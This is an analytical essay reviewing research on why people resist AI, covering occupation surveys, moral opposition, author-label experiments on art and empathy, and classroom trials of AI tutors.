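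An occupation can count as ambivalent even when a large minority of raters find AI clearly repugnant there. If 15 of 25 raters give an occupation a 2 and the other 10 find AI clearly repugnant there and give it a 6, the average is 3.6 and the range runs from about 2.8 to 4.4, which makes the occupation ambivalent. The 12% also depends on sample size, because more raters would narrow the ranges and move some ambivalent occupations to one side or the other. The scale also partly repeats what it is meant to explain, since anyone who agrees that a job should stay off limits however advanced AI becomes has largely answered the question about advanced AI.

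According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, participants rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists, even when told that the AI was better, faster and cheaper. These jobs involve care, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Participants accepted AI for data entry and transport planning, and would have accepted machines as cashiers before the technology was ready. But they rejected AI in some jobs that it is increasingly able to do, including those of school psychologists and fraud examiners. Fraud examiners aren't carers, so a wish for human warmth can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people also want someone to be accountable for work that can end in an accusation.

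Occupations are a crude unit for this purpose. The US government's list, which Friis and Riley used, has a single entry for interpreters and translators, so it groups Ines with interpreters who explain diagnoses to hospital patients. Someone could insist on a human interpreter in the hospital but not care whether a person wrote the subtitles.

Downes and colleagues asked academics and people in communications what they did and didn't use generative AI for, and why, and found that they decided task by task. An academic they call Leanne would let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Bella, who works in marketing, would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to make a whole show poster. A better model would not obviously change either woman's decision, and the public would be unlikely to group either of their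 jobs with the priesthood.

### Opponents who say that benefits would not move them

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht and colleagues studied people who object to AI. They first measured the moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much as in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) organisms. Moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks, since editors choose them to attract readers, but the comparison suggested that psychologists could study opposition to AI as they had studied opposition to GM food.

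That research identifies consequence-insensitive opposition by asking people whether they would stay opposed however great the benefits or small the risks. In a 2016 study, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin asked opponents of GM food whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the Americans they surveyed, 64% opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents said yes. The AI paper, which Inbar co-wrote, adds two further signs of a moral conviction. Quantity insensitivity means regarding a little of something as no less wrong than a lot, and universalism means regarding it as wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom.

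Across representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application, and most opponents showed all three signs. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and AI in law disregarded the possible risks and benefits. This was not true of opponents of the fourth application it covered, so people who dislike a use of AI don't automatically disregard its risks and benefits.

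Another early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people did not oppose using AI, and that most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. Either of these main findings is misleading alone. If 44% of the public oppose an application and more than half of them would never accept it, then between 22% and 44% of the public would never accept it. For an application that only 6% oppose, the range is between 3% and 6%.

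The two teams counted different things, so this result need not contradict Friis and Riley's conclusion that most resistance depends on performance. Someone who thinks AI is still too unreliable to replace a data-entry clerk counts as resistant in Friis and Riley's first question but not in their second. If asked whether they opposed AI in data entry, the same person might well say no, and so would not count as an opponent. The people who do call themselves opponents are a smaller and more determined group.

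Their answers also predicted how much they used AI later. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues invited them back 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. Those who had moralised AI one standard deviation more than average, which is more than about five out of six participants, used it 42% less often than the average participant.

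That is better evidence than another questionnaire because people gave something up, but it doesn't prove that moral conviction caused the refusals. Someone who finds chatbots tiresome, or has never learned to use them well, might avoid them in the task and also condemn them more readily in a survey.

### What people hold against AI besides risk

More accurate AI would presumably seem less risky and more useful. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, measured how much people consider things other than risk and benefit. They listed 100 things that people or organisations might do with AI, or to it, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each of 589 Americans rated 12 of these actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Participants also marked whether each action was risky, created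 benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability.

Eriksson and his colleagues then predicted each action's average acceptability from the other 99 actions, using the share of participants who had ticked each description. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. Predictions using only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%. The table shows how many points acceptability would be predicted to change on the seven-point scale if everybody ticked a description instead of nobody.

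| Description | Personal uses | Uses by organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Creates benefit | +2.7 | +1.1 (could be chance) |
| Dishonest | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| Unnatural | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.1 (could be chance) | −1.0 |

Suppose 60% of people consider a company's use of AI risky, and a better model reduces this to 20%. The predicted gain is 0.4 × 1.6, or about 0.6 points. If 60% also consider the use unnatural, the predicted loss from that is 0.6 × 2.6, or about 1.6 points, both before and after the improvement. Accuracy alone therefore might not improve the reputation of AI in organisations much. It could help more with personal uses, where people who see a benefit are much more accepting.

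The 91.4% figure is for average ratings. Individuals' ratings are much less predictable, since only 37% of their variance came from differences between the actions. People may also tick "risky" or "dishonest" because they already dislike an action. To allow for this, the team averaged the descriptions from people who found an action acceptable and those who didn't, giving both groups equal weight. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variance, which is still a lot but just below the 50% target the team had set for the main analysis.

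Supporters and opponents agreed fairly well about which actions were risky, dishonest or unnatural, but very little about which were beneficial. So opponents don't seem to be attributing every fault to everything they dislike.

People's own explanations are harder to interpret. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 participants whether developers should build AI for particular uses, such as acting as a lawyer, a primary-school teacher or a nutrition adviser. They sorted the answers into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, which treat the action as right or wrong in itself. Participants gave rule-based reasons more often when they rejected a use, and some of those reasons were that a human is needed for empathy or interaction.

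Participants also had to complete a sentence about what would change their minds. This is a sensible way to find out what an objection rests on, but it can't show how many people would never change their minds, because it assumes that something would. The reasons people give don't settle whether they would change their minds either. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues found that people who moralised AI typically defended their opposition in practical terms. People may complain about errors and still object once the errors are gone, or cite a rule and then abandon it for a large enough benefit.

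### Unexamined intuition, or a principle

Michael Inzlicht, a University of Toronto psychologist and co-author of the moralisation paper, interprets the refusals harshly. In Heterodox Academy's talk announcement, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), he argues that moralisation makes people ignore evidence, forgo benefits and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), he complains that people hold strong opinions they "sometimes refuse to interrogate".

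Inzlicht's best evidence is that some people would still oppose uses of AI if the problems they cite were fixed. If Ines's colleague Duarte says he opposes AI subtitles because they are full of mistakes, but would oppose perfect ones just as much, the mistakes can't be his whole reason. The pattern of answers across different uses also supports Inzlicht. Participants who were stricter than others about AI art tended to be stricter about the other uses too, so a single underlying score for each person, a "latent factor", explained the answers better than separate concerns about each use. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found something similar in three studies with 804 participants. When AI flagged statistical signs of possible prejudice, people's trust in its verdict depended on how positive they were about AI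 in general.

But Duarte may also have other reasons, such as his lost income, and may have mentioned the mistakes because he expected them to convince other people.

The single factor could also come from an objection to how AI was made. Suppose somebody opposes AI because a few companies built it from work they never paid for. That objection applies equally to art, law and companionship, so the person would be equally strict about all of them. Greater benefits wouldn't change their mind, just as better quality doesn't sway someone who refuses to buy stolen goods. Yet the objection may disappear if a cooperative trains a model on work that its members contribute. An objection can therefore pass the researchers' test for moral conviction even if it is entirely about who made the AI and how.

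In other areas of life, refusing to bargain isn't a sign of poor thinking. Most people would not sell their vote at any price, even if the buyer promised to use it more wisely. Their refusal is as insensitive to consequences as that of any opponent of AI art. It is also easy to defend, because a market in votes would make elections reflect wealth instead of citizens' choices. Many people who refuse have probably never worked out this defence, but they are still right. So we can learn from a refusal how firmly someone holds a view, but not how they came to hold it or whether it is sound.

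Inzlicht's charge is fair when the question is empirical, such as how much water a data centre uses or how often a model invents a legal case. Anyone who won't look at the figures on those questions is reasoning badly. But figures can't settle whether it is acceptable for a model to comment on a proposed law in a citizen's place.

In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) considers whether people may reasonably treat opposition to AI as non-negotiable. According to Inzlicht's introduction, she agrees that this position could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about moralisation. That seems the right question, and the answer probably differs by application. A blanket refusal is harder to defend than a refusal to let machines hear confessions, because "AI" covers both a spellchecker and a weapon.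 People who draw lines as Leanne and Bella do are in a stronger position, since they can say which uses they accept or reject and why.

### Whether people really imagine the improvement

All this assumes that participants accepted the scenario, and psychologists have made that mistake before. In a famous example of apparent moral intuition, Jonathan Haidt told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with no harm to anyone. Many students condemned the act but struggled to say why. Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the exercise in 2015 and found that most participants didn't believe that no one was harmed. Hardly any participants accepted the story and still condemned the act without being able to give a reason.

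Participants might have the same trouble with an AI that "outperforms" a priest or a therapist. A data-entry keyer's performance is easy to measure, but a believer may think that a confession requires a priest, and so reject the premise that a machine could perform the task at all. A patient may refuse an AI therapist because they doubt it would keep secrets, which is an objection to its performance. Both would count as unmoved by better AI.

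Friis and Riley's survey may also be biased in the other direction. Participants rated the same occupation twice, for current AI and then for a better version, so they could see what the researchers had changed. Some may have raised their rating because it seemed inconsistent not to. Asking different people each question would avoid this problem but require more participants. Answers to national polls have barely changed as real models have improved, which is another reason not to treat 58% as a forecast.

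### Whether refusals last

People who call a value absolute sometimes relent easily. In experiments from 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked participants who had ruled out any trade-off to consider counterexamples or cases where the harm was very small or unlikely, and many backed down. They concluded that such values are often strong opinions that people hold weakly. The survey of opponents of AI did not challenge them in this way. Participants' behaviour 573 days later suggests that moral attitudes to AI are fairly durable, but the AI in that task offered only a modest benefit, and a parent whose child needs a diagnosis might decide otherwise.

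Arguments can also change how moral an attitude is. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) gave Americans messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and non-moral messages persuaded people, but attitudes became more moralised after the moral messages and less moralised after the non-moral ones. An opponent of AI who talks only about cost may therefore win people over to a position that they will later give up in exchange for other benefits. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* ends by suggesting that practical arguments alone won't overcome moral resistance. These experiments give some reason to doubt that, though they tested practical arguments against the technology, not for it.

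Familiarity may make some people less likely to refuse AI. Eriksson and his colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use of AI were more likely to accept it, and less likely to call it risky, dishonest or unnatural. In the journal version (2026), they describe this as a mechanism of attitude change. But they surveyed each person only once, so it is just as possible that people try the uses they already find acceptable. The link was weaker for uses by organisations, which people often don't choose, than for personal uses, as we would expect if choice explains part of it.

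Objections to a practice can weaken or strengthen over time. Many Americans were hostile to in vitro fertilisation while it was hypothetical, but polls found most of them in favour soon after the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978. The objection to selling votes, by contrast, grew stronger. Candidates in eighteenth-century England bought votes openly, and it took a secret ballot and strict limits on campaign spending to make the practice as disreputable as it is now. Early surveys would have been a poor guide to which of these two objections people would still hold today.

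### A trial that raises the offer

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a planned trial that could measure refusals better. It would ask about 1,500 Americans to choose between human decision-makers and AI, in either courts or warfare. In half the cases, a person could authorise or override each of the AI's decisions. Participants would first choose when both gave equal results. The researchers would then offer AI that was 1% better, then 5%, and so on up to 100%, separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. Anyone who refused every offer on every measure would count as a "never-switcher".

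This design could separate cost from quality, which Friis and Riley combined, and show what difference in cost would lead people to drop an objection, if any would. Chan and Kurtis registered it before collecting data in the second half of May 2026, so the registration describes the method but has no results. The results will be more relevant to AI judges and weapons than to AI essays and subtitles.

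*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by asking people whether they agree with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper notes that these questions don't test whether opposition depends on outcomes, because they don't vary civilian harm, legality or performance. Someone who agrees with "never" might still accept an autonomous weapon that killed half as many civilians, which is roughly the choice Chan and Kurtis would give them.

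They would also let participants adjust a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against AI in weapons or courts. Leaving the donation alone would earn a 75-cent bonus, while doubling or cancelling it would earn nothing. This is meant to test whether people will give up money for their convictions. But only one participant, drawn at random, would have their choice carried out, so with 1,500 participants the average cost of giving up the bonus would be a twentieth of a cent, a smaller sacrifice than the 573-day task required.

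### The owner nobody varied

None of these surveys asked people to imagine AI with a different owner. Chan and Kurtis vary "governance", but they mean human oversight of each decision. They also measure trust in technology companies, which could show whether people who distrust those companies refuse AI more often, but not whether they would accept it from somebody they trusted.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) asked 578 participants to judge humans, computer programs and AI systems doing tasks such as diagnosing cancer. Participants found AI less acceptable than a human, and it made no difference whether the description said "AI" or "computer program". They found AI more acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. The organisation behind a system can therefore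 affect moral judgements of it, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer state, charitable or shareholder ownership, because a high-status organisation such as a famous hospital could have any of the three.

Researchers could easily design an experiment on ownership. They could describe the same subtitling model to four groups, varying whether it belonged to a streaming company or a translators' cooperative and whether it was error-prone or perfect. They would also need to say whose subtitles had trained it, because people might otherwise assume that a cooperative had asked permission and a company hadn't. If opponents refused the company's perfect model but accepted the cooperative's, their opposition would be about ownership, even if it had sounded absolute. If they refused both, the researchers would still need to ask about a cooperative whose members still write the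 subtitles themselves.

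## Experiments that change only the stated author

Someone who says they would refuse even a perfect AI therapist may have failed to imagine one. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving people a real picture, story or message and changing only what they say about its author. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a person made it, and the others read that AI did. Both groups rate the same item, so a gap between their ratings must come from what people think or feel about the author, not from the item's quality.

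In a blind comparison, people judge unlabeled works, usually one by a person and one by a model. Unless they guess which is which, their choices depend on the works and not on their opinion of AI. Blind comparisons therefore show how much a better model could achieve, and label experiments give some idea of the resistance it would still meet. The two can't be separated completely, because a label can also affect how good a work looks. If viewers believed a model had subtitled one of Ines's films, they might see mistakes she never made.

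### Blind comparisons of prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. Three AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, but no writer judged their own.

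The reported odds ratios imply that the trained writers thought the AI excerpt was better written in only about 27% of pairs, while general readers thought so in about 57%. The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After that, the trained writers preferred the AI excerpt 58% of the time and the general readers 70% of the time. Both groups also thought the AI excerpt sounded more like the author. This seems to be partly because the fine-tuned model used fewer clichés.

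All three models are now well out of date, so a critic who objects only that AI writes badly has a weak case, at least for short passages. But the improvement came from fine-tuning on the authors' own books, which strengthens the objection about consent.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts might allow some training on copyrighted books if companies disclose which texts are AI-generated. Disclosure would protect authors only if readers care about the label, and a blind experiment can't show whether they do. Even readers who care might buy the AI book if it is much cheaper.

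The evidence about author labels on prose and poetry is mixed. Earlier experiments found that people struggled to tell AI poems from human ones, though they disliked the AI poems once they knew AI had written them. But in a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, readers found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones regardless of who they believed had written them. Researchers have studied labels on pictures and comforting messages more thoroughly.

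### Paintings with a false name

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on pictures. Labelling a picture as AI-made had a moderate negative effect on how people judged its meaning and the skill and creativity behind it, and a small negative effect on how much they liked it or felt moved by it. The label even had a small effect on how they judged basic features such as colour and shape, so some complaints about the quality of AI art may result from the label.

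The gap varied a lot. It was larger among older people and in online experiments, and smaller in laboratories and galleries (Dolan 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*). De Rooij also pointed out that many experiments presented AI as an independent artist, although artists mostly use it as a material. Participants may have been reacting to the idea of a machine replacing the artist.

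In one of the cleaner experiments, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Will people embrace AI art?*) showed 60 Chinese students 80 AI-made paintings and put invented human names on half of them. The students rated the paintings with human names 0.63 to 0.92 standard deviations higher for creativity, beauty, refinement and how much they liked them. Another group had rated the paintings without labels and found no difference between the two halves. These gaps are larger than most in this field, perhaps because every student saw both labels and could work out what the researchers were comparing.

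### Words of comfort

Emotional support is a harder test for AI, because people seeking support may want more than well-chosen words. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but half the participants believed that another participant had written theirs.

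Participants who believed a human wrote the reply rated it as more empathic than the other group did, by 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. With 272 participants, the replication is too small to show that the gap has grown, but it provides no evidence that better replies have closed it.

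When people judge only the wording, they rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found this for three models, and it cites Desmond Ong and colleagues' estimate, based on 19 earlier results, that the average advantage is 0.54 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of the label in Rubin's first study, so a reply correctly labeled as AI could still be rated above a person's.

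In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, by Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), 556 participants found AI's replies more compassionate than people's, even when they knew whether AI or a person had written each one. In one of the experiments, the human replies came from trained crisis responders. But the participants were reading replies to somebody else. AI's replies also tend to follow a template, so a person who liked the first might tire of them after reading several.

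Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little sign of a label gap. They asked people to rate relationship advice written by people or by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI-written advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. That difference didn't pass the strict statistical test they had chosen. The actual author affected the ratings more than the label did.

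This weakens the claim that an AI label always lowers ratings, but it doesn't contradict Rubin's result. Festor's participants judged advice for an imaginary friend, whereas Rubin's had just described an experience of their own. If people want somebody to care about them, the label should matter more to the person receiving the reply than to an onlooker. Festor's team had also selected the AI texts that looked most human, so some participants may not have believed the AI label.

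In ordinary life, people usually know whether they are talking to a person, and they can choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies that were honestly labelled. Across four studies, people chose a human reply between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

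In the last of these studies, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, chose whether a human or an AI would reply to each, and later received some of the replies. They chose the human 58% of the time, though about a quarter mostly chose AI. The human replies came from strangers online, and more people would presumably have chosen a friend. The ratings are less informative than the choices because people rated only replies from a source they had picked.

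So some people prefer a human even when they like the machine's words better. Rubin's participants were willing to wait considerably longer for a human reply than take an AI one immediately. A better model would have difficulty overcoming that preference, because they aren't waiting for a better reply. But 58% is not far from the 50% we would expect if nobody cared, so not everyone has the preference, and for most people it isn't absolute.

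### What the label makes people think

A label gap shows that authorship matters to people but not why. They may think that AI made no effort or felt nothing. They may resent what it does to artists, or expect its work to be bad. A few experiments have tried to separate these reasons.

To test whether effort affects how people rate art, Zhang and colleagues invented a painting model called SuperPainter. Participants read that its makers had spent four years and 500 million yuan on it, and that it took 30 to 40 minutes to produce a picture. They rated its paintings as more creative, beautiful and refined than those of "ordinary" AI, but less so than those of human artists. They didn't like its paintings any more than the ordinary AI's. Effort may explain part of the gap in ratings between AI and human paintings. But a model that cost 500 million yuan also sounds better, so participants may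 have been responding to its expected quality.

Effort can't explain Wenger's results so easily, because participants thought that AI had put more effort into its replies than people had. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words. The harder participants thought a human had tried, the more cared for they felt, but this link was weaker for AI.

Feeling is a better-supported explanation. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared emotion and concern. Zhao also found clear gaps for these two qualities, but the gap for understanding of the situation was small and could be due to chance. People seem fairly willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but not that it feels for them. A more accurate model would improve the understanding they already accept.

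Some people also think creativity is uniquely human. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are labeled as AI-made* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants felt less awe at a painting labeled as AI-made, although AI had made both paintings they saw. The entire gap came from participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. That belief is partly about what machines can do, so better machines could change it, but it may also be about what deserves to count as creative, which better machines couldn't change.

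The clearest evidence about fairness to artists comes from another of Zhang's experiments, in which 120 participants chose between paintings labelled as the work of a company's employees and paintings labelled as AI's. Half read that the company wanted AI to assist its artists. The other half read that it was thinking of replacing them and would consider cutting jobs if the AI did well. Those who read about replacement picked the AI paintings much less often, by 1.26 standard deviations when asked which painting they preferred. They may have been trying to save the artists' jobs as much as judging the pictures. But even participants who expected AI to help the artists chose the paintings labelled as human work more often, so job losses can't be the whole explanation.

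Emory Business' *AI art: what should fair compensation look like* (2024) describes experiments with AI images of subjects such as Willy Wonka in the style of named artists, including Frida Kahlo and Ansel Adams. In some of them, people considering whether to buy the images on T-shirts or as wall art valued an image more highly if they knew that the artist linked to it would get some of the money. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) proposes paying artists from AI product revenue according to how much value their work added, or else restricting the data companies can train their models on.

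Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports research in which people became less comfortable with AI art, and with its value, as they learned more about how it was made. In one experiment, participants looked at AI landscapes and portraits based on the work of the painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them first read that the model was trained on a large collection of art with the artists' names attached. Familiarity may not always make people accept AI, since using a tool and learning how it was built may have opposite effects.

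These experiments show that payment and knowledge can change how people value an AI picture. They don't show whether people would value an AI picture as much as a painting by a person if the artists whose work trained the model had consented and been paid. Testing that would require labeling the same picture as human-made for some viewers and AI-made for others, and varying what viewers are told about whose work trained the model and who got the money.

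Of these explanations, a better model could probably do most about suspicion of low quality. Across 440 results from experiments published between 2002 and 2023, on products and services as different as investment advice and robots, an AI label lowered people's responses by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The gap was about 0.5 where AI performed worse than people, and about 0.1, which could be chance, where it performed better. Zhang's last experiment fits this pattern. Students rated ideas for using new materials, such as belts made from a flexible resin, and the AI label made no significant difference to how novel or useful they found them. People don't mark down everything that AI produces, and they seem to mind most when they expected the work to come from a person.

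### Why someone might want it human-made

Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* distinguishes three reasons for caring about the label "human-made", and they sort these results quite well. One buyer may care only about the product, and choose human writing because AI writing is repetitive. Another may care about the process, because it lets the maker exercise skill and judgement or express a view they hold. A third may have a political reason, wanting their money to go to artists instead of large technology companies, much as some people buy fair-trade coffee or union-made goods.

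| What the buyer cares about | Would a better model satisfy them? | Would a cooperative that owns the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Yes, once its work is good enough | No, unless it also builds a better model |
| The process | No | No, unless its members still do the work |
| Whom the purchase supports | No | Yes, if the money reaches the people they want to support |

Chakrabarty's general readers behaved like people who care about the product, but the test was blind, so they had nothing else to judge. People valued images more when the artist was paid, which fits the political reason, as does the reaction to the threatened illustrators. Rubin's participants, who waited for a human reply, cared about where it came from. Someone may hold all three views at once, or different views about different things. The Prindle Institute suggests that most people would prefer a machine's precision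 to the charm of hand-mixed medicines.

The political reason is less simple than the table suggests. If Ines's cooperative sells machine-made subtitles and divides the fees among its members, that should satisfy a customer who wants to support translators, but not one who wants to support translation, because nobody in the cooperative is translating. A "cooperative-made" label would need to specify which of the two customers were paying for.

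"Human-made" has a similar problem. Prindle Institute notes that miners, electricians, data labellers and the people who wrote the training texts all contribute to a model's output, so in that sense people made it. A customer who cares about the process presumably wants somebody to have chosen the particular words or brushstrokes. In three experiments with 560 participants, people liked an artist's work less when AI had been involved, especially if it had carried out the artist's idea, so audiences seem to value the execution as well as the idea. The effect was weaker when participants learned how much the artist had contributed, which a seller could disclose without changing the model or its owner.

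### Whether the gap is a mistake, and whether it will last

Researchers often call the label gap a bias, which is the right word if only the product matters, since identical paintings should then get identical ratings. But someone who loses a wedding ring and receives an exact copy isn't making a mistake if they still miss the original. Zhang and her colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been appreciating human creativity rather than making an error. Either would produce the same ratings, so the experiment can't show which is the case.

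Such an experiment also can't show that AI's work is worth less. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person offering it. A child may not recognise a parent's concern, and a patient who distrusts psychologists may avoid therapy that would help. By the same reasoning, a high rating doesn't show that a chatbot cares. Ratings also can't show whether the students who received a condolence email written with ChatGPT's help were right to be upset.

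The gap may also shrink with time. De Rooij thinks resistance to AI art could be transitional, like early hostility to photography, and the weaker effect among younger people gives this some support. But they might become stricter as they age, and the experiments De Rooij combined ended in September 2024. In the larger set of 440 results, the average gap fell from about 0.4 standard deviations in 2015–2019 to about 0.1 from 2020 onwards. By then people's judgements of AI showed no gap, but their feelings about it still did, as we would expect if better performance improves judgements sooner than feelings.

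The gap could also close because people come to rate human writing lower. Some of Rubin's participants suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a reply they believed was human, and they found it less empathic and supportive. Zhao's smaller replication found no clear effect. Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on Rubin's study, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. People would then rate a person's letter as they now rate a machine's. Better models would make this more likely because they leave fewer clues to who wrote what, and a change of owner would not prevent it.

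Audiences can also be satisfied while the people who make things lose something. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $75 an excerpt and estimated that a novel-length manuscript from one of them would cost $25,000. The unedited text from a fine-tuned model cost a median of $81. These figures show what a publisher might save, but not what a young writer gains from trying to sound like Marilynne Robinson. Readers couldn't tell us that either, even if they always preferred the machine's version.

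## Trials of whether design can protect skill and motivation

A teacher can find out what young writers gain from writing by testing them after taking the AI away, which readers' ratings can't show. Such tests help assess the reply that objections about lost skill are really about design. For example, a model could write Ines's subtitles for her or only check their timing. If people lose skill when a model works one way but keep it when the same model works another way, designers can prevent some of the loss without making the model more accurate or changing who owns it.

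### One model, two designs

In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues tested at a Turkish high school whether design can protect students' skills. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in PNAS. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

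The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints rather than the full solution.

| How the class practised | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
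| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with students who had no AI, the GPT Base group did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The GPT Tutor group did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve learning, and the margin of error allows for a gain of only about two points. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam. A school therefore can't rely on students to choose the design that protects them.

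GPT Tutor gave hints and was also more accurate than GPT Base. Teachers had written the correct solution and common mistakes into its instructions, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. To test whether these errors lowered exam scores, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems that resembled the ones GPT Base got wrong. The chatbot's reasoning errors sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Students most often just asked for the answer, and they seem to have copied it whether it was right or wrong.

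This suggests that a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have harmed learning, but the evidence is weaker than the 17% figure implies. The researchers' estimates imply a loss of about 3.5 points in the exam for problems that GPT Base always got right, compared with 5.4 points overall, and the smaller loss could be due to chance. The exam also came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show whether the students would have caught up by the end of the year.

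### Why other tutors did better or worse

A trial in Sierra Leone did find a gain. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools. The team randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that responds mostly with questions, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to write and run the maths tests.

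Teachers planned each of these lessons. They introduced the topic, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, and led a discussion afterward. Only 5% of the conversations were attempts to get a direct answer. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets, the pair work or the lesson plan, and Google's team writes that the intervention "is not a technological fix".

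Students who started stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who began one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a student who began one standard deviation below. Google's team wants its tutors to help weaker students most, and writes that this "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities like accuracy".

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools with students who were all behind in maths. Randomly chosen year groups used Khan Academy's practice problems in their daily remedial sessions, with one-click access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach students without giving answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

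Students hardly used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and turned to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial therefore provides considerable evidence about what happens when asking for help is optional, but little about how Khanmigo affects students who talk to it. Chalkbeat reports that Khan Academy has since redesigned its site to encourage more students to use the tutor.

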